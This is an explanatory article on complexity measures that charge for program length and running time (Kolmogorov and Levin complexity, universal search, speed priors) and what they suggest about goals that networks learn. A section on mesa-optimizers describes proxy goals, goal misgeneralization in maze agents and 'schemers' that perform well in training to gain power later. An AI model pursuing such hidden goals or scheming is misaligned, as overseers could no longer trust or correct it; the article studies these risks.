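# Complexity measures that charge for program length and running time, and what they imply about learned goals

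## Programs, description length and two kinds of learned solution

Computer scientists can measure the complexity of a piece of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The best-known measure of this kind, Kolmogorov complexity, counts only the program's length in bits. Other measures also count its running time; Levin complexity, for example, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the length. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin started the field in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin extended it in the 1970s, with questions about prediction and randomness in mind.

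AI safety researchers have since used the same measures to reason about what neural networks learn. Training gives a network one internal way of solving its task, though many others would have scored just as well. If training tends to favour solutions that are simple by one of these measures, the choice of measure affects what kind of solution to expect, including whether the network pursues a goal and which one.

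### One program out of very many

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs on a set of examples come close to the desired ones. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that each setting of the weights determines one function from inputs to outputs, and that learning consists in finding a good setting. One can also think of each setting as a program, since a trained network carries out a series of operations on an input and returns an output. Zach Furman defends a strong version of this view in his essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, arguing that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms that explain the data. It is harder to dispute the weaker claim that training selects one program from an enormous set,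 and that the examples alone do not determine which one.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a small case to illustrate how little examples determine. An unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number from 0 to 18. A learner has seen that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what it does with 0. Each of the sixteen unseen inputs could go to any of nineteen values, so 19^16 functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations, and they split evenly over the nineteen possible answers for 0. Almost anyone would guess 0, on the theory that the function returns whatever it receives. Another function that fits is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19. It matches all three observations because the product is zero at those points, but it sends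 0 to 9.

A learner who treats all the fitting functions as equally likely has therefore learned nothing about 0 or any other unseen input. Experience with earlier problems does not help, because those problems are themselves a set of examples, and the same count applies to the next problem.

Inductive bias is the usual name for whatever makes training favor one solution over another that fits the data equally well. In a neural network, it can come from the architecture, the rule that updates the weights, or penalties that the designers add.

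Real networks clearly have such a bias. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones. The networks still fitted the training images almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to find. The same architectures could presumably have memorised the true labels too, but when trained on those labels they did well on images they had never seen. For linear models, theorists can prove that the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, ends at the fitting solution whose weights are smallest overall. It is less settled what determines the solution that training reaches in deep networks.

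A popular explanation of why neural networks generalise is that training favours simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that classical learning theory does not support this explanation. Its theorems connect good performance on new data to a small or inflexible *class* of models. The researchers know of no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual model, so calling a model simple does not by itself explain why it generalises. This is a good objection to the explanation, but it has less force against the narrower claim that predictions about learned goals depend on, which is that training tends to find solutions with short descriptions.

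### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a program is the number of bits needed to write it down. Many programs can produce the same output, and the length of the shortest one is the output's Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, writes it as

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where x is the output, U is a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program), p ranges over the programs that make U print x, and l(p) is the length of p in bits.

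A program that prints "01" 500,000 times, producing a string of a million bits, needs a loop, an instruction to print "01", and the number 500,000, which takes about 19 bits. The whole program might be about a hundred bits long. For a million bits from coin flips, the shortest program is almost certainly one that contains the string and prints it, so the complexity is about a million bits. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

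A string can look random and still have low complexity. The first million binary digits of π show no obvious pattern, but a short program computes them.

If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip, a particular program p, with length |p|, has probability 2^-|p|. This is the simplicity prior, which ignores running time. A 100-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program, whatever the two programs do. (The weights add up to at most one only if no valid program is the beginning of another, a condition that Hutter includes in the definition of the machine.) In Solomonoff induction, a learner starts from this prior, discards every program that contradicts the data, and predicts with the rest in proportion to their weights. For the puzzle about the nineteen numbers, this procedure favours the expected answer, 0, because "return the input" is shorter than the cubic formula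 in any ordinary programming language.

The phrase "any ordinary programming language" hides a difficulty, because lengths depend on the computer U. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Cosma Shalizi's notebook page *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015) gives the short form of the argument. Suppose V is some other universal computer. U can run any program meant for V once it has an emulator for V, so

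K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V),

where K_U(V) is the length of the shortest such emulator. The emulator has the same length whatever x is. Changing the reference machine therefore shifts description length by at most a constant, and for long enough strings the constant stops mattering.

The constant can matter a good deal for a single string. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that the constant is fixed only once the two machines are chosen. Someone who starts from a given string and then picks the machines can make the difference in complexity as large as they like. For example, an engineer could build a computer on which the cubic formula is a one-bit instruction. Arguments about learned solutions usually compare two particular programs, so they have this problem too. If one program is shorter by a few hundred bits, a different reference machine could reverse the order.

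*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the length of an ordinary program is easy to compute, but it is much less clear how to measure the complexity of the function that a neural network computes. Bit counts for solutions inside a network are best read as rough estimates on an unspecified machine.

Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, even with the machine fixed. Shalizi gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program P could compute the complexity of any string. Then one could write a program V that goes through all strings, shortest first, uses P to compute the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is greater than the length of V. But V prints that string, so the string's complexity is at most the length of V. This is a contradiction, so P cannot exist.

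The practical obstacle to computing K(x) is time. To find the shortest program for x, we would have to run all the short candidates and see which print x. However long we waited, some would still be running, and there is no general method for telling whether they will ever stop. The search therefore gives improving upper bounds on K(x), but we can't tell when the bound will stop improving.

### Two programs for one maze

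*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to apply these ideas to what a network might learn. The task is to take a maze as input and output a path from start to finish. The training data contain only one maze, which is long and complicated.

One program that solves the task is a list of turns: left, left, right, and so on. Another is a general path-finder, which reads the maze, takes the finish as its target, and tries routes until one reaches it. Suppose the correct route passes 10,000 junctions with two exits each. The list then takes 10,000 bits, while a compact path-finder might take 2,000 bits, whatever the size of the maze. The simplicity prior would favour the path-finder by a factor of 2^8,000. With only 500 junctions, the list would be shorter and the prior would favour it instead. A strong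 enough pressure towards short descriptions can therefore produce a program that solves every maze, even though training rewarded solving only one.

The path-finder is a learned search program of the kind Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Such a program searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that it represents explicitly and internally. "Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below", since the program sits one level beneath the training process that found it.

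The list of turns is a heuristic solution, which means it consists of stored rules or responses and does not search for actions that serve a represented goal. Heuristic solutions can perform well. For example, a program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by applying a handful of rules, without looking ahead.

The two kinds of solution differ in internal structure, which may not show in their behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably without running any algorithm to do so. In the training maze, the list and the path-finder output the same path, so they get the same score. If one corridor on that path is blocked, the list leads into the wall, while the path-finder looks for a way round. Real networks are unlikely to fit so neatly into one kind or the other. Hubinger and colleagues concede that "optimizer" has no general and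 precise definition and that it would be hard to say whether a given network contained one. This is a real weakness in a theory about when optimizers appear.

A program that has a goal may not have the one its designers intended. A proxy goal matches the training objective on the training data but may differ from it elsewhere. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Pursuing "reach a door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward in those mazes, but the two goals can earn different rewards in a maze with a blue door.

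Langosco and colleagues built a working example of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. A later study of one of the group's networks, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), found that the network went to the corner in some mazes but to the cheese in others. Neither result establishes that the agent searches for anything, since a stored tendency to move up and to the right could explain much of the same behaviour. The experiments are therefore better evidence that training can leave the goal undetermined than that networks contain search programs.

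A schemer is a model that performs well in training because it has worked out that doing so serves a different, longer-term goal. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses the term for models that do this to gain power later for themselves or other AIs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, applies it to any AI that seeks some consequence of being selected by training.

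### What description length leaves out

Path-finders, lists of turns and schemers differ in how much computing they do each time they run, which description length does not measure. For example, suppose one program counts to 2^30 and then prints a single 1, and another counts to 2^85 and does the same. They differ only in the exponent, and 30 and 85 both fit in seven bits, so the programs have the same description length and the same probability under the simplicity prior. On a machine that counts a billion steps a second, the first finishes in about one second and the second in about 1.2 billion years.

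Running time does not matter to an idealised learner with unlimited computing power. A network has limited computation, so it cannot use a solution that takes too long to run, however short its description. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised that penalising description length favours search programs, while penalising running time disfavours them.

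## Levin complexity: program length plus the logarithm of running time

Levin complexity puts description length and running time into a single number. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, write it as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log2 t(p, x) },

where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x, and the minimum is again over all programs that print x. The quantity inside the braces is the program's Kt cost.

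If the two programs that count to 2^30 and to 2^85 before printing a 1 are each 100 bits long, their Kt complexities are about 130 and 185. Each doubling of the running time adds only one bit. A computer that runs a billion steps a second completes about 2^55 steps in a year, so a year of computing adds only about 55 bits to a program's Kt complexity, about the size of seven characters of plain text.

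Length and time can be combined in many other ways. Levin complexity uses the logarithm of time because of a problem-solving method that Levin published in 1973, now known as universal search or Levin search.

### Universal search, phase by phase

Universal search is for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a large number is a standard example, since you can check proposed factors by multiplying them. The method searches for a program that prints a correct answer. It can't wait for each candidate program to finish before starting the next, because some never finish.

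The search therefore works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of length at most i from the beginning for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so a program that is one bit longer gets half as many steps. The search checks everything the programs print. If none of them prints a correct answer, the next phase doubles each program's number of steps and adds the programs of length i+1.

A program that needs t steps finishes in phase i if t ≤ 2^(i−|p|). Taking logarithms of both sides and moving |p| across gives

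|p| + log2 t ≤ i.

The left side is the Kt cost. Filan and colleagues point out that a program finishes in phase i exactly when its Kt cost is at most i.

Suppose only three programs solve some problem. Program A is 2 bits long and needs 64 steps, B is 4 bits long and needs 8 steps, and C is 8 bits long and needs 2 steps. The last four columns show how many steps each program gets in phases 6 to 9.

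| Program | Length | Steps needed | Kt cost | Phase 6 | Phase 7 | Phase 8 | Phase 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 64 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 9 | none | none | 1 | 2 |

The search finds B in phase 7 and stops. A, the shortest of the three, would have taken one more phase, and C, the fastest, would have taken two more.

Most of the steps in each phase go to programs that fail. There are 2^l programs of length l, and each gets 2^(i−l) steps, so together they use 2^i steps. Lengths run from 1 to i, so the phase takes i·2^i steps. Phase 7 takes 896 steps, of which A and B use 40.

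The factor of i disappears if no valid program is the beginning of another. The fractions 2^-|p| then add up to at most one, so the whole phase takes at most 2^i steps. Hutter describes universal search in this form, with each program p receiving a fraction 2^-|p| of the computing time.

### The guarantee and its constant

Suppose some program p solves the problem in t steps. The search reaches p by the first phase whose number i is at least |p| + log2 t. Rounding up to a whole number at most doubles the phase, so 2^i is less than 2·2^|p|·t. The earlier phases together take less time than this last one could, which brings in another factor of two. Leaving aside the time for checking answers, universal search therefore finishes within

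4 · 2^|p| · t

steps. Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues, in *Frontier Search*, give a bound of the same form, with a 2 in place of the 4, for a version that runs all the programs in parallel and never restarts them.

The factor 2^|p| depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If some program factors n-digit numbers in about n^3 steps, universal search also factors them in time proportional to n^3, plus the time needed to check answers. Fortnow concludes in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity* that if any polynomial-time factoring algorithm exists, universal search is already one, even if nobody ever discovers the algorithm it ends up running.

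The constant is enormous. For a 100-bit program, 2^100 is about 10^30, and a computer doing a billion steps a second would need some 40 trillion years to run that many steps. A useful factoring program would be much longer than 100 bits, so Fortnow treats the theorem as a curiosity in most cases. Hutter credits Schmidhuber with the first practical variants, which reuse parts of earlier solutions and tackle problems in order of increasing difficulty.

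The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the one with the smallest 2^|p|·t determines the search time. Length appears as an exponent because each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, while running time is a multiplier. The logarithm of the product is |p| + log2 t, which is the Kt cost. This is why Hutter can describe Kt(x) as the logarithm of the time that universal search takes to produce x. Levin called 2^Kt(x), up to a constant factor, the "age" of x.

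### Why one bit for one doubling

Levin complexity sets w = 1 in the general form |p| + w·log2 t, so one bit of program length counts the same as one doubling of running time. As Sun and colleagues put it, if two programs have the same total and one is m bits shorter, the shorter one runs 2^m times as long. For any w, a search that follows the general form gives each program 2^((i−|p|)/w) steps in phase i.

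w = 1 is the largest weight on running time that keeps the search time proportional to t. With w = 2, most of each phase goes to the longest programs, because there are so many of them, and the time to reach a solution grows roughly as 2^|p|·t². A solution that takes a thousand times as long to run then takes a million times as long to find. With w = 1/2, the search time stays proportional to t, but the constant factor rises from about 2^|p| to about 2^(2|p|).

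This is a good reason to use w = 1 when searching through programs in order of complexity. Gradient descent does not search this way, so this is no reason to expect w = 1 in a trained neural network.

Sun and colleagues argue that even for program search, the right trade-off between length and speed depends on the purpose. Someone who wants the most compact description of a file should put more weight on length, while someone who will run the program every day should put more on speed. Their method, Frontier Search, accepts a wide range of formulas for weighing the two and always carries out the next step that scores lowest under the chosen formula.

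The method does need some penalty for running time, though. If only program length counts, extra steps add no penalty, so the method runs the first program forever if that program never stops. The same obstacle makes Kolmogorov complexity impossible to compute, and a penalty for running time removes it.

### A fixed cut-off, and a charge for every step

Time-bounded complexity, written K^t with a raised t, is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a fixed number of steps. Programs that exceed the limit are excluded, and only length matters among the rest. K^t may be a closer match than Kt for a neural network that uses the same amount of computation on every token.

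Fortnow sets the time limit as a function of the output's length, not the program's. A program of a few dozen bits can print a million zeros, but it needs at least a million steps to do so. The program would look extremely slow if its running time were compared with its own length, even though it spends nearly all that time writing the output.

Eric Allender's measure, |p| + t, adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm, as Levin's does, so one step counts as much as one bit of program length. Printing x takes at least one step per bit, so the total for any program that prints the whole string would exceed the string's length. Allender therefore requires the program to produce only one bit at a time. Given a position i, it must return the i-th bit of x within t steps.

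These measures can rank the same two programs differently. Suppose two programs, Slow and Fast, produce the same string. Each does nearly all its work before it can print anything, so producing one bit takes about as long as producing the whole string. Slow is 100 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, about a million. Fast is 115 bits long and takes 2^10 steps, or 1,024.

| Measure | Slow | Fast | Favours |
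|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 100 | 115 | Slow |
| Kt | 120 | 125 | Slow |
| K^t with a limit of 2^25 steps | 100 | 115 | Slow |
| K^t with a limit of 2^15 steps | over the limit | 115 | Fast |
| Allender's measure | 1,048,676 | 1,139 | Fast |

Fast saves ten doublings of running time, which takes ten bits off its total under Kt, but its extra length adds fifteen. Under Allender's measure the same saving takes off more than a million bits. A program that stored a table of half a million bits and looked up the answer quickly would have a smaller total than Slow under that measure, but a much larger one under Kt.

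A theorem in Fortnow's survey connects Allender's measure to circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logical operations. Circuits of polynomial size can solve a yes-or-no problem if and only if the Allender complexity of the list of its answers, for all inputs of up to n bits, grows no faster than a polynomial in n. This fits with how circuits work, since every gate adds to a circuit's size whether it helps to store an answer or to compute one.

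### What a change of machine does to the exchange rate

By the invariance theorem, switching to another universal computer shifts description length by at most a constant. Emulation also takes time, though, and Kt counts time. Filan and colleagues assume that a universal machine can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, which turns t steps into about t^c steps for some constant c. The logarithm of t^c is c·log2 t. If the emulator is e bits long, a program from the old machine has a cost on the new one of

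|p| + e + c·log2 t.

The emulator adds the same e bits to every program, so it doesn't affect which of two emulated programs scores lower. The factor c does affect this, because using w = 1 on the new machine is equivalent to using w = c on the old one.

For example, Slow has a Kt value of 120 on the original machine and Fast has 125, so Slow's is lower. On an emulator with a quadratic slowdown (c = 2), leaving out e, Slow's value is 100 + 40 = 140 and Fast's is 115 + 20 = 135, so the order reverses. In general, if one program is D bits shorter but needs R more doublings of running time, the order reverses whenever D lies between R and c·R. Here D is 15, R is 10 and c·R is 20.

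Simulating one standard model of computation on another can square the running time. A one-tape Turing machine may need around t² steps to reproduce t steps of a two-tape machine, because its single head has to travel back and forth between distant parts of the tape. Squaring the running time adds 20 bits to Kt for a program that takes 2^20 steps and 1,000 bits for one that takes 2^1,000 steps, so the increase has no upper limit.

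Kt changes much less when the emulator's slowdown is milder. If the emulator multiplies every running time by the same number k, the logarithm goes up by log2 k, and Kt shifts by a constant just as description length does. A thousandfold slowdown adds only about 10 bits. Universal machines with several tapes can come close to a constant-factor slowdown, simulating t steps of any other multi-tape machine in about t·log2 t steps. That adds log2 log2 t bits, which is 6 bits for a program that runs for 2^64 steps.

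Complexity theorists usually deal with the problem by convention. For example, *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fixes a time-efficient universal machine before defining its measures. A polynomial slowdown doesn't affect a theorem that only separates polynomial time from anything longer, but it matters much more when someone compares two particular solutions that a network might learn. Nobody has established which machine's steps correspond to a network's operations, so anyone whose argument requires w to be exactly 1 also needs to justify their choice of machine.

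### How hard Kt is to compute

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. Kt(x), rounded up to a whole number, is the number of the first phase of universal search in which some program prints x. The search always succeeds eventually, because some program contains x and prints it. For a string of n bits, the length of such a program plus the logarithm of its running time is about n + log2 n plus a constant, so the search ends by roughly that phase. This may take around 2^n steps or somewhat more, which is already infeasible for a string of 100 bits.

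Showing that no faster method exists is much harder. Researchers usually study a yes-or-no version called the Minimum Kt Problem (MKtP), the task of deciding whether Kt(x) is at most a given number s. Fortnow reports strong evidence that problems of this kind are difficult. Allender and colleagues showed that every problem solvable in exponential time, including some that provably need exponential time, reduces to recognising strings whose Kt is at least half their length.

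This does not prove that a fast algorithm for Kt cannot exist, because the reductions rely on a separate piece of stored advice for each input length. A fast algorithm for Kt would therefore show that exponential-time problems become easy with a modest amount of advice. The standard proof that some problems need exponential time does not rule that out, because it covers only algorithms without advice.

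On October 13, 2026, Goldberg and colleagues described proving that no polynomial-time algorithm computes Kt as a longstanding open problem, which they trace back at least to 2006. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives one possible route to a proof. If a deterministic algorithm could learn small circuits from queries even slightly faster than by trying all 2^n inputs, then MKtP would have no polynomial-time solution.

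The date matters because AI systems settled many neighbouring questions that autumn. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) describes OpenAI's release in early October of 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. Fortnow's index of the results in theoretical computer science and related fields, *OpenAI Math* (2026), has no heading about Kt. Goldberg and colleagues called the problem open about a week after the release.

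Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture on November 23. The conjecture says that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. Like the conjectured hardness of Kt, this is a claim that no efficient method exists, but it concerns algebraic circuits and does not settle whether Kt is hard to compute. P versus NP, the most famous question of this type, was still open on December 3, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

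Goldberg and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for a close relative of Kt. Their version lets a program make guesses as it runs, provided that every sequence of guesses leads either to x or to a report of failure, and that at least one leads to x. Deciding whether a string's complexity in this sense is below a given number takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some constant ε greater than zero. This makes it more plausible that Kt is also hard to compute, although the proof does not extend to Kt.

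Finding the program with the smallest sum of length and log running time, out of all possible programs, is hard. Comparing two known programs on a fixed machine is easy if both finish in reasonable time, because one can count their bits and steps. For a solution inside a neural network, it is often unclear how to count either.

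## Speed priors: probabilities that fall with running time

Levin complexity gives each string a score, but a learner needs probabilities to predict how a sequence will continue. A speed prior is a probability distribution that gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first speed prior in 2000 because the simplicity prior ignores running time.

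### Schmidhuber's postulate

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber asked how probable different histories of the universe are if some process computes them. Whoever runs that process presumably has limited time and memory, so histories that are harder to compute should be rarer. He therefore postulated that the total probability of all data that even the most efficient method cannot compute within time t is inversely proportional to t. *The New AI* (2003) restates this as an upper limit of about 1/t. On a computer that runs a billion steps a second, everything that takes more than a second to compute would share a probability of about one in a billion, and everything that takes more than a year would share about one in 30 quadrillion.

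Schmidhuber's postulate makes the strong assumption that a machine computes the observations themselves. Even radioactive decay would then follow a hidden pattern, produced by a short, fast generator of random-looking numbers. Solomonoff assumed only that a program could calculate the probability of each observation, which leaves room for real chance. Schmidhuber's prior also gives a probability of at most 2^-n that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it has lasted so far.

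Fundamental physics is a difficult case for this argument because the simplicity prior seems to describe it better. Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that the equations of quantum mechanics fit on a page but are notoriously slow to simulate. Physicists know many shortcuts that give nearly the same results faster, but there is no sign that nature uses them. Hubinger allows that a speed prior might suit things that evolved to save energy, such as brains.

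### From the phases of universal search to a probability

Schmidhuber built the prior from universal search, which in phase i runs each program p of length at most i for 2^(i−|p|) steps. The modified procedure, called FAST, does not check for a correct answer and simply prints whatever the programs produce. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so Schmidhuber gave it half the probability:

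S_Fast(x) = Σ_i 2^-i · Σ_(p →_i x) 2^-|p|.

The outer sum runs over the phases, and the inner sum runs over the programs whose output in phase i begins with x. So S_Fast(x) is the probability that a sequence starts with x, which a learner needs when it has seen only the start of the sequence.

Schmidhuber also gave an algorithm that samples from this prior by tossing a coin. It tosses until the coin lands heads, then sets a budget of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. Next it starts a universal computer with no program. Whenever the computer needs another bit of program, the algorithm tosses the coin to choose the bit and halves the budget. The run stops when the computer has used up its budget. Most runs are short, but the average running time is infinite because each doubling of the budget is half as likely as the last.

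An earlier version of this sampler searched for programs that wrote the weights of small neural networks. Schmidhuber reports that on several toy problems these networks generalised better than ones trained by standard methods. The search used an assembler-like language and capped running time, so it is only loose evidence about the prior.

Filan and colleagues proposed a more direct definition in 2016:

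S_Kt(x) = Σ_(p → x) 2^-|p| / t(p, x).

This speed prior gives each program p its weight under the simplicity prior divided by its running time t. That equals 2^−(|p| + log2 t), where |p| + log2 t is the program's Kt cost.

### Why S_Fast counts length twice

The two definitions look similar, but Filan and colleagues showed that S_Fast weights programs differently. Their proof follows one program p through the phases.

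A program finishes in phase i exactly when its Kt cost is at most i. It therefore first prints x in the phase whose number is its Kt cost, rounded up to a whole number. Call this phase j. There it adds 2^-j · 2^-|p| to the sum. It also prints x in every later phase, adding half as much each time, so its total contribution is

2 · 2^-j · 2^-|p|.

Rounding up adds less than one to the Kt cost, so 2^-j is at most 2^-|p|/t and more than half of that. The program's total contribution is therefore between one and two times

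2^-|p|/t · 2^-|p| = 2^(−2|p|)/t.

Adding up over all programs gives, to within a factor of two,

S_Fast(x) = Σ_(p → x) 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x).

The second factor of 2^-|p| comes from the coin-tossing sampler's budget. Each extra bit of program halves the probability once because the coin must come up correctly for that bit. It also halves the remaining budget, so the sampler must start with a budget twice as large, which is half as likely.

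Under S_Fast, then, a program's cost is 2|p| + log2 t. This ranks programs in the same order as |p| + ½·log2 t, so the exchange rate w is 1/2. S_Fast therefore gives time half as much weight, relative to length, as Levin complexity does.

This can change which program gets more weight. For example, suppose programs A and B print the same string, but A is 2 bits long and needs 64 steps, while B is 4 bits long and needs 8 steps. The weights below omit the constant factor in S_Fast.

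| Prior | Weight of A | Weight of B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity prior | 1/4 | 1/16 | A, by 4 to 1 |
| S_Fast | 1/1,024 | 1/2,048 | A, by 2 to 1 |
| S_Kt | 1/256 | 1/128 | B, by 2 to 1 |

Compared with the simplicity prior, S_Fast shifts weight towards the faster program, but not enough to put it ahead of the slower one. An argument that "the speed prior" would favour some learned solution could therefore hold for S_Kt but fail for S_Fast.

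The choice of machine also matters here. On an emulator that squares every running time, S_Fast ranks the emulated programs in the same order as S_Kt ranked them on the original machine. Schmidhuber recommended machines with several work tapes to avoid such quadratic slowdowns.

### What the postulate leaves open

S_Kt also satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate. To prove this, let C be the set of strings that no program prints within t steps, although programs do print each of their shorter beginnings in that time. Every string that takes longer than t steps starts with a member of C, so it is enough to add up the probabilities of the members:

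Σ_(x in C) S_Kt(x) = Σ_(x in C) Σ_(p → x) 2^-|p| / t(p, x)

≤ (1/t) · Σ_(x in C) Σ_(p → x) 2^-|p|

≤ 1/t.

The second line holds because all these programs run for more than t steps. The third holds because no member of C is the beginning of another. The same is therefore true of the programs, so the fractions 2^-|p| add up to at most one.

The proof for S_Kt also works for any prior with weights 2^(−a|p|)/t^b, where a and b are at least 1. Such a prior has an exchange rate of b/a, which can be any positive number. The postulate therefore does not determine how many bits of program length a doubling of running time should be worth, though limited resources may be a good reason to penalise running time.

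Schmidhuber also proved that under S_Fast, programs that fall further and further behind the fastest ones lose their share of the probability as a sequence grows. Filan and colleagues proved the same for S_Kt. Suppose a 50-bit program needs n³ steps to print the first n symbols of a sequence, and a 60-bit program needs n². Under the simplicity prior, the shorter program always has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. Under S_Kt the ratio is 1,024/n, so the weights are equal at 1,024 symbols, and after a million the longer, faster program has about a thousand times the weight. Under S_Fast the weights are equal only at about a million symbols, because the longer program's ten extra bits count twice.

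The general argument compares one fast program with all the slow ones together. If every slow program takes at least g(n) steps, their combined weight under S_Kt is at most 1/g(n). A program p that takes f(n) steps has a weight of 2^-|p|/f(n) on its own. The slow programs' weight, as a fraction of the fast program's, is therefore at most

2^|p| · f(n)/g(n),

which shrinks to zero if g grows faster than f.

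The factor 2^|p| can delay this for a very long time. For the 60-bit program and all rivals that need at least n³ steps, the bound is 2^60/n, which is uninformative until the sequence has more than 10^18 symbols. The theorem also does not apply to a program that is always a thousand times slower than its rival. Such a program takes a one-time penalty of about ten bits, and its share never falls any further.

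### How well the priors predict

Schmidhuber argued that a learner using the Speed Prior would predict well if the data came from a similar prior. Filan and colleagues gave the first guarantees for other data. In their setting, a learner predicts each symbol in turn and receives a loss between 0 and 1. They compare its total loss with that of a predictor that uses the true probabilities.

Their main theorem covers every source that is "estimable in polynomial time", meaning that some polynomial-time program can calculate the probability of any string to within a constant factor. Over the first n symbols, a learner using S_Kt has an extra loss of at most order √(n log n), so the extra loss per symbol goes to zero as n grows. For a million symbols, the bound is about 4,000 times a constant that depends on the source.

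On sequences without any randomness, both priors do much better. If a program prints the sequence in polynomial time, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically. Filan and colleagues derive this from a general loss bound, but there is also a simple way to see it. The learner always predicts the symbol with the higher probability. Whenever it is wrong, the symbol that actually came next had at most half of the remaining probability, so the probability of the whole sequence so far is cut at least in half. After m errors it is at most 2^-m. But the program that prints the sequence guarantees a probability of at least 2^-|p|/t under S_Kt. The number of errors is therefore at most

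|p| + log2 t,

the program's Kt cost.

For a 100-bit program that takes n² steps, this allows at most 140 errors in the first 2^20 symbols (about a million) and 160 in the first 2^30 (about a billion). The corresponding limits for S_Fast are 240 and 260, again because length counts twice. A learner using the simplicity prior would make at most 100 errors, however long the sequence, but nobody could compute its predictions.

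Counting program length twice causes a more serious problem for random sequences. No short program prints a long series of coin tosses, so any program that prints one has to contain a record of the outcomes. With an efficient code, recording a series x with probability μ(x) takes about log2(1/μ(x)) bits. S_Kt therefore gives the series a probability of at least μ(x) divided by a polynomial in n, and the theorem follows. S_Fast counts the recorded bits twice, so the same reasoning guarantees only μ(x)² divided by a polynomial.

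If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, someone who knows this will always predict heads and be wrong about 100,000 times in a million tosses. Recording the outcomes takes about 469,000 bits, and S_Fast counts those bits a second time. With these extra bits, the general loss bound allows more than a million extra errors in a million tosses, so it guarantees nothing here.

This does not prove that S_Fast predicts badly, since a better proof might exist. Filan and colleagues suspect that the guarantee fails for S_Fast but left the question open, and nobody appears to have settled it since. The logarithmic bound holds for deterministically computed data, which is what Schmidhuber designed the prior for, so the question matters more for anyone who applies S_Fast to noisy data.

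Later work has mostly pursued other questions. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a version of S_Kt that Filan defined in 2015 for agents whose actions affect what they observe. It proves that if such an agent follows a fixed policy and uses S_Kt to estimate how much reward the policy will bring, its average estimation error goes to zero. The proof assumes that the environment is estimable in polynomial time and that the agent looks only a bounded distance ahead.

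### How long the priors take to compute

Both speed priors, unlike the simplicity prior, can be computed to any desired accuracy, but the known methods are extremely slow. Filan and colleagues run the phases of FAST one by one and stop when the remaining phases can no longer change the result much.

For S_Fast, all the phases after phase k together add at most 2^(−k) to a string's probability. The probability of an n-bit string is never much less than 2^(−2n), so about 2n phases are enough to approximate it. Running them takes exponential time, roughly 2^(2n) steps.

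Computing S_Kt takes far more phases, because after phase k the search may have left a huge number of programs longer than k bits untried. Besides their length, the only thing sure to reduce these programs' contribution is the time they take to read their own bits. The proof can therefore only limit the uncounted probability to about 2/k. Making this limit small compared with the probability of an n-bit string may take around 2^n phases, and so around 2^(2^n) steps.

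Computing S_Fast for a 20-bit string takes about 2^40 steps, ignoring smaller factors, or 18 minutes at a billion steps a second. For S_Kt, the number of steps has more than 300,000 digits. These are upper limits, and Filan and colleagues did not know how far a better algorithm could lower them.

No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate either prior, however. Suppose a polynomial-time program could approximate S_Kt. We could then build a sequence one symbol at a time by computing which symbol is more likely under the approximation and writing down the other one. Each symbol takes polynomial time, so the whole sequence is computable in polynomial time. By the earlier bound, a learner using the approximation can make only logarithmically many errors on this sequence. But the learner is wrong about every symbol, which is a contradiction. A similar argument works for S_Fast.

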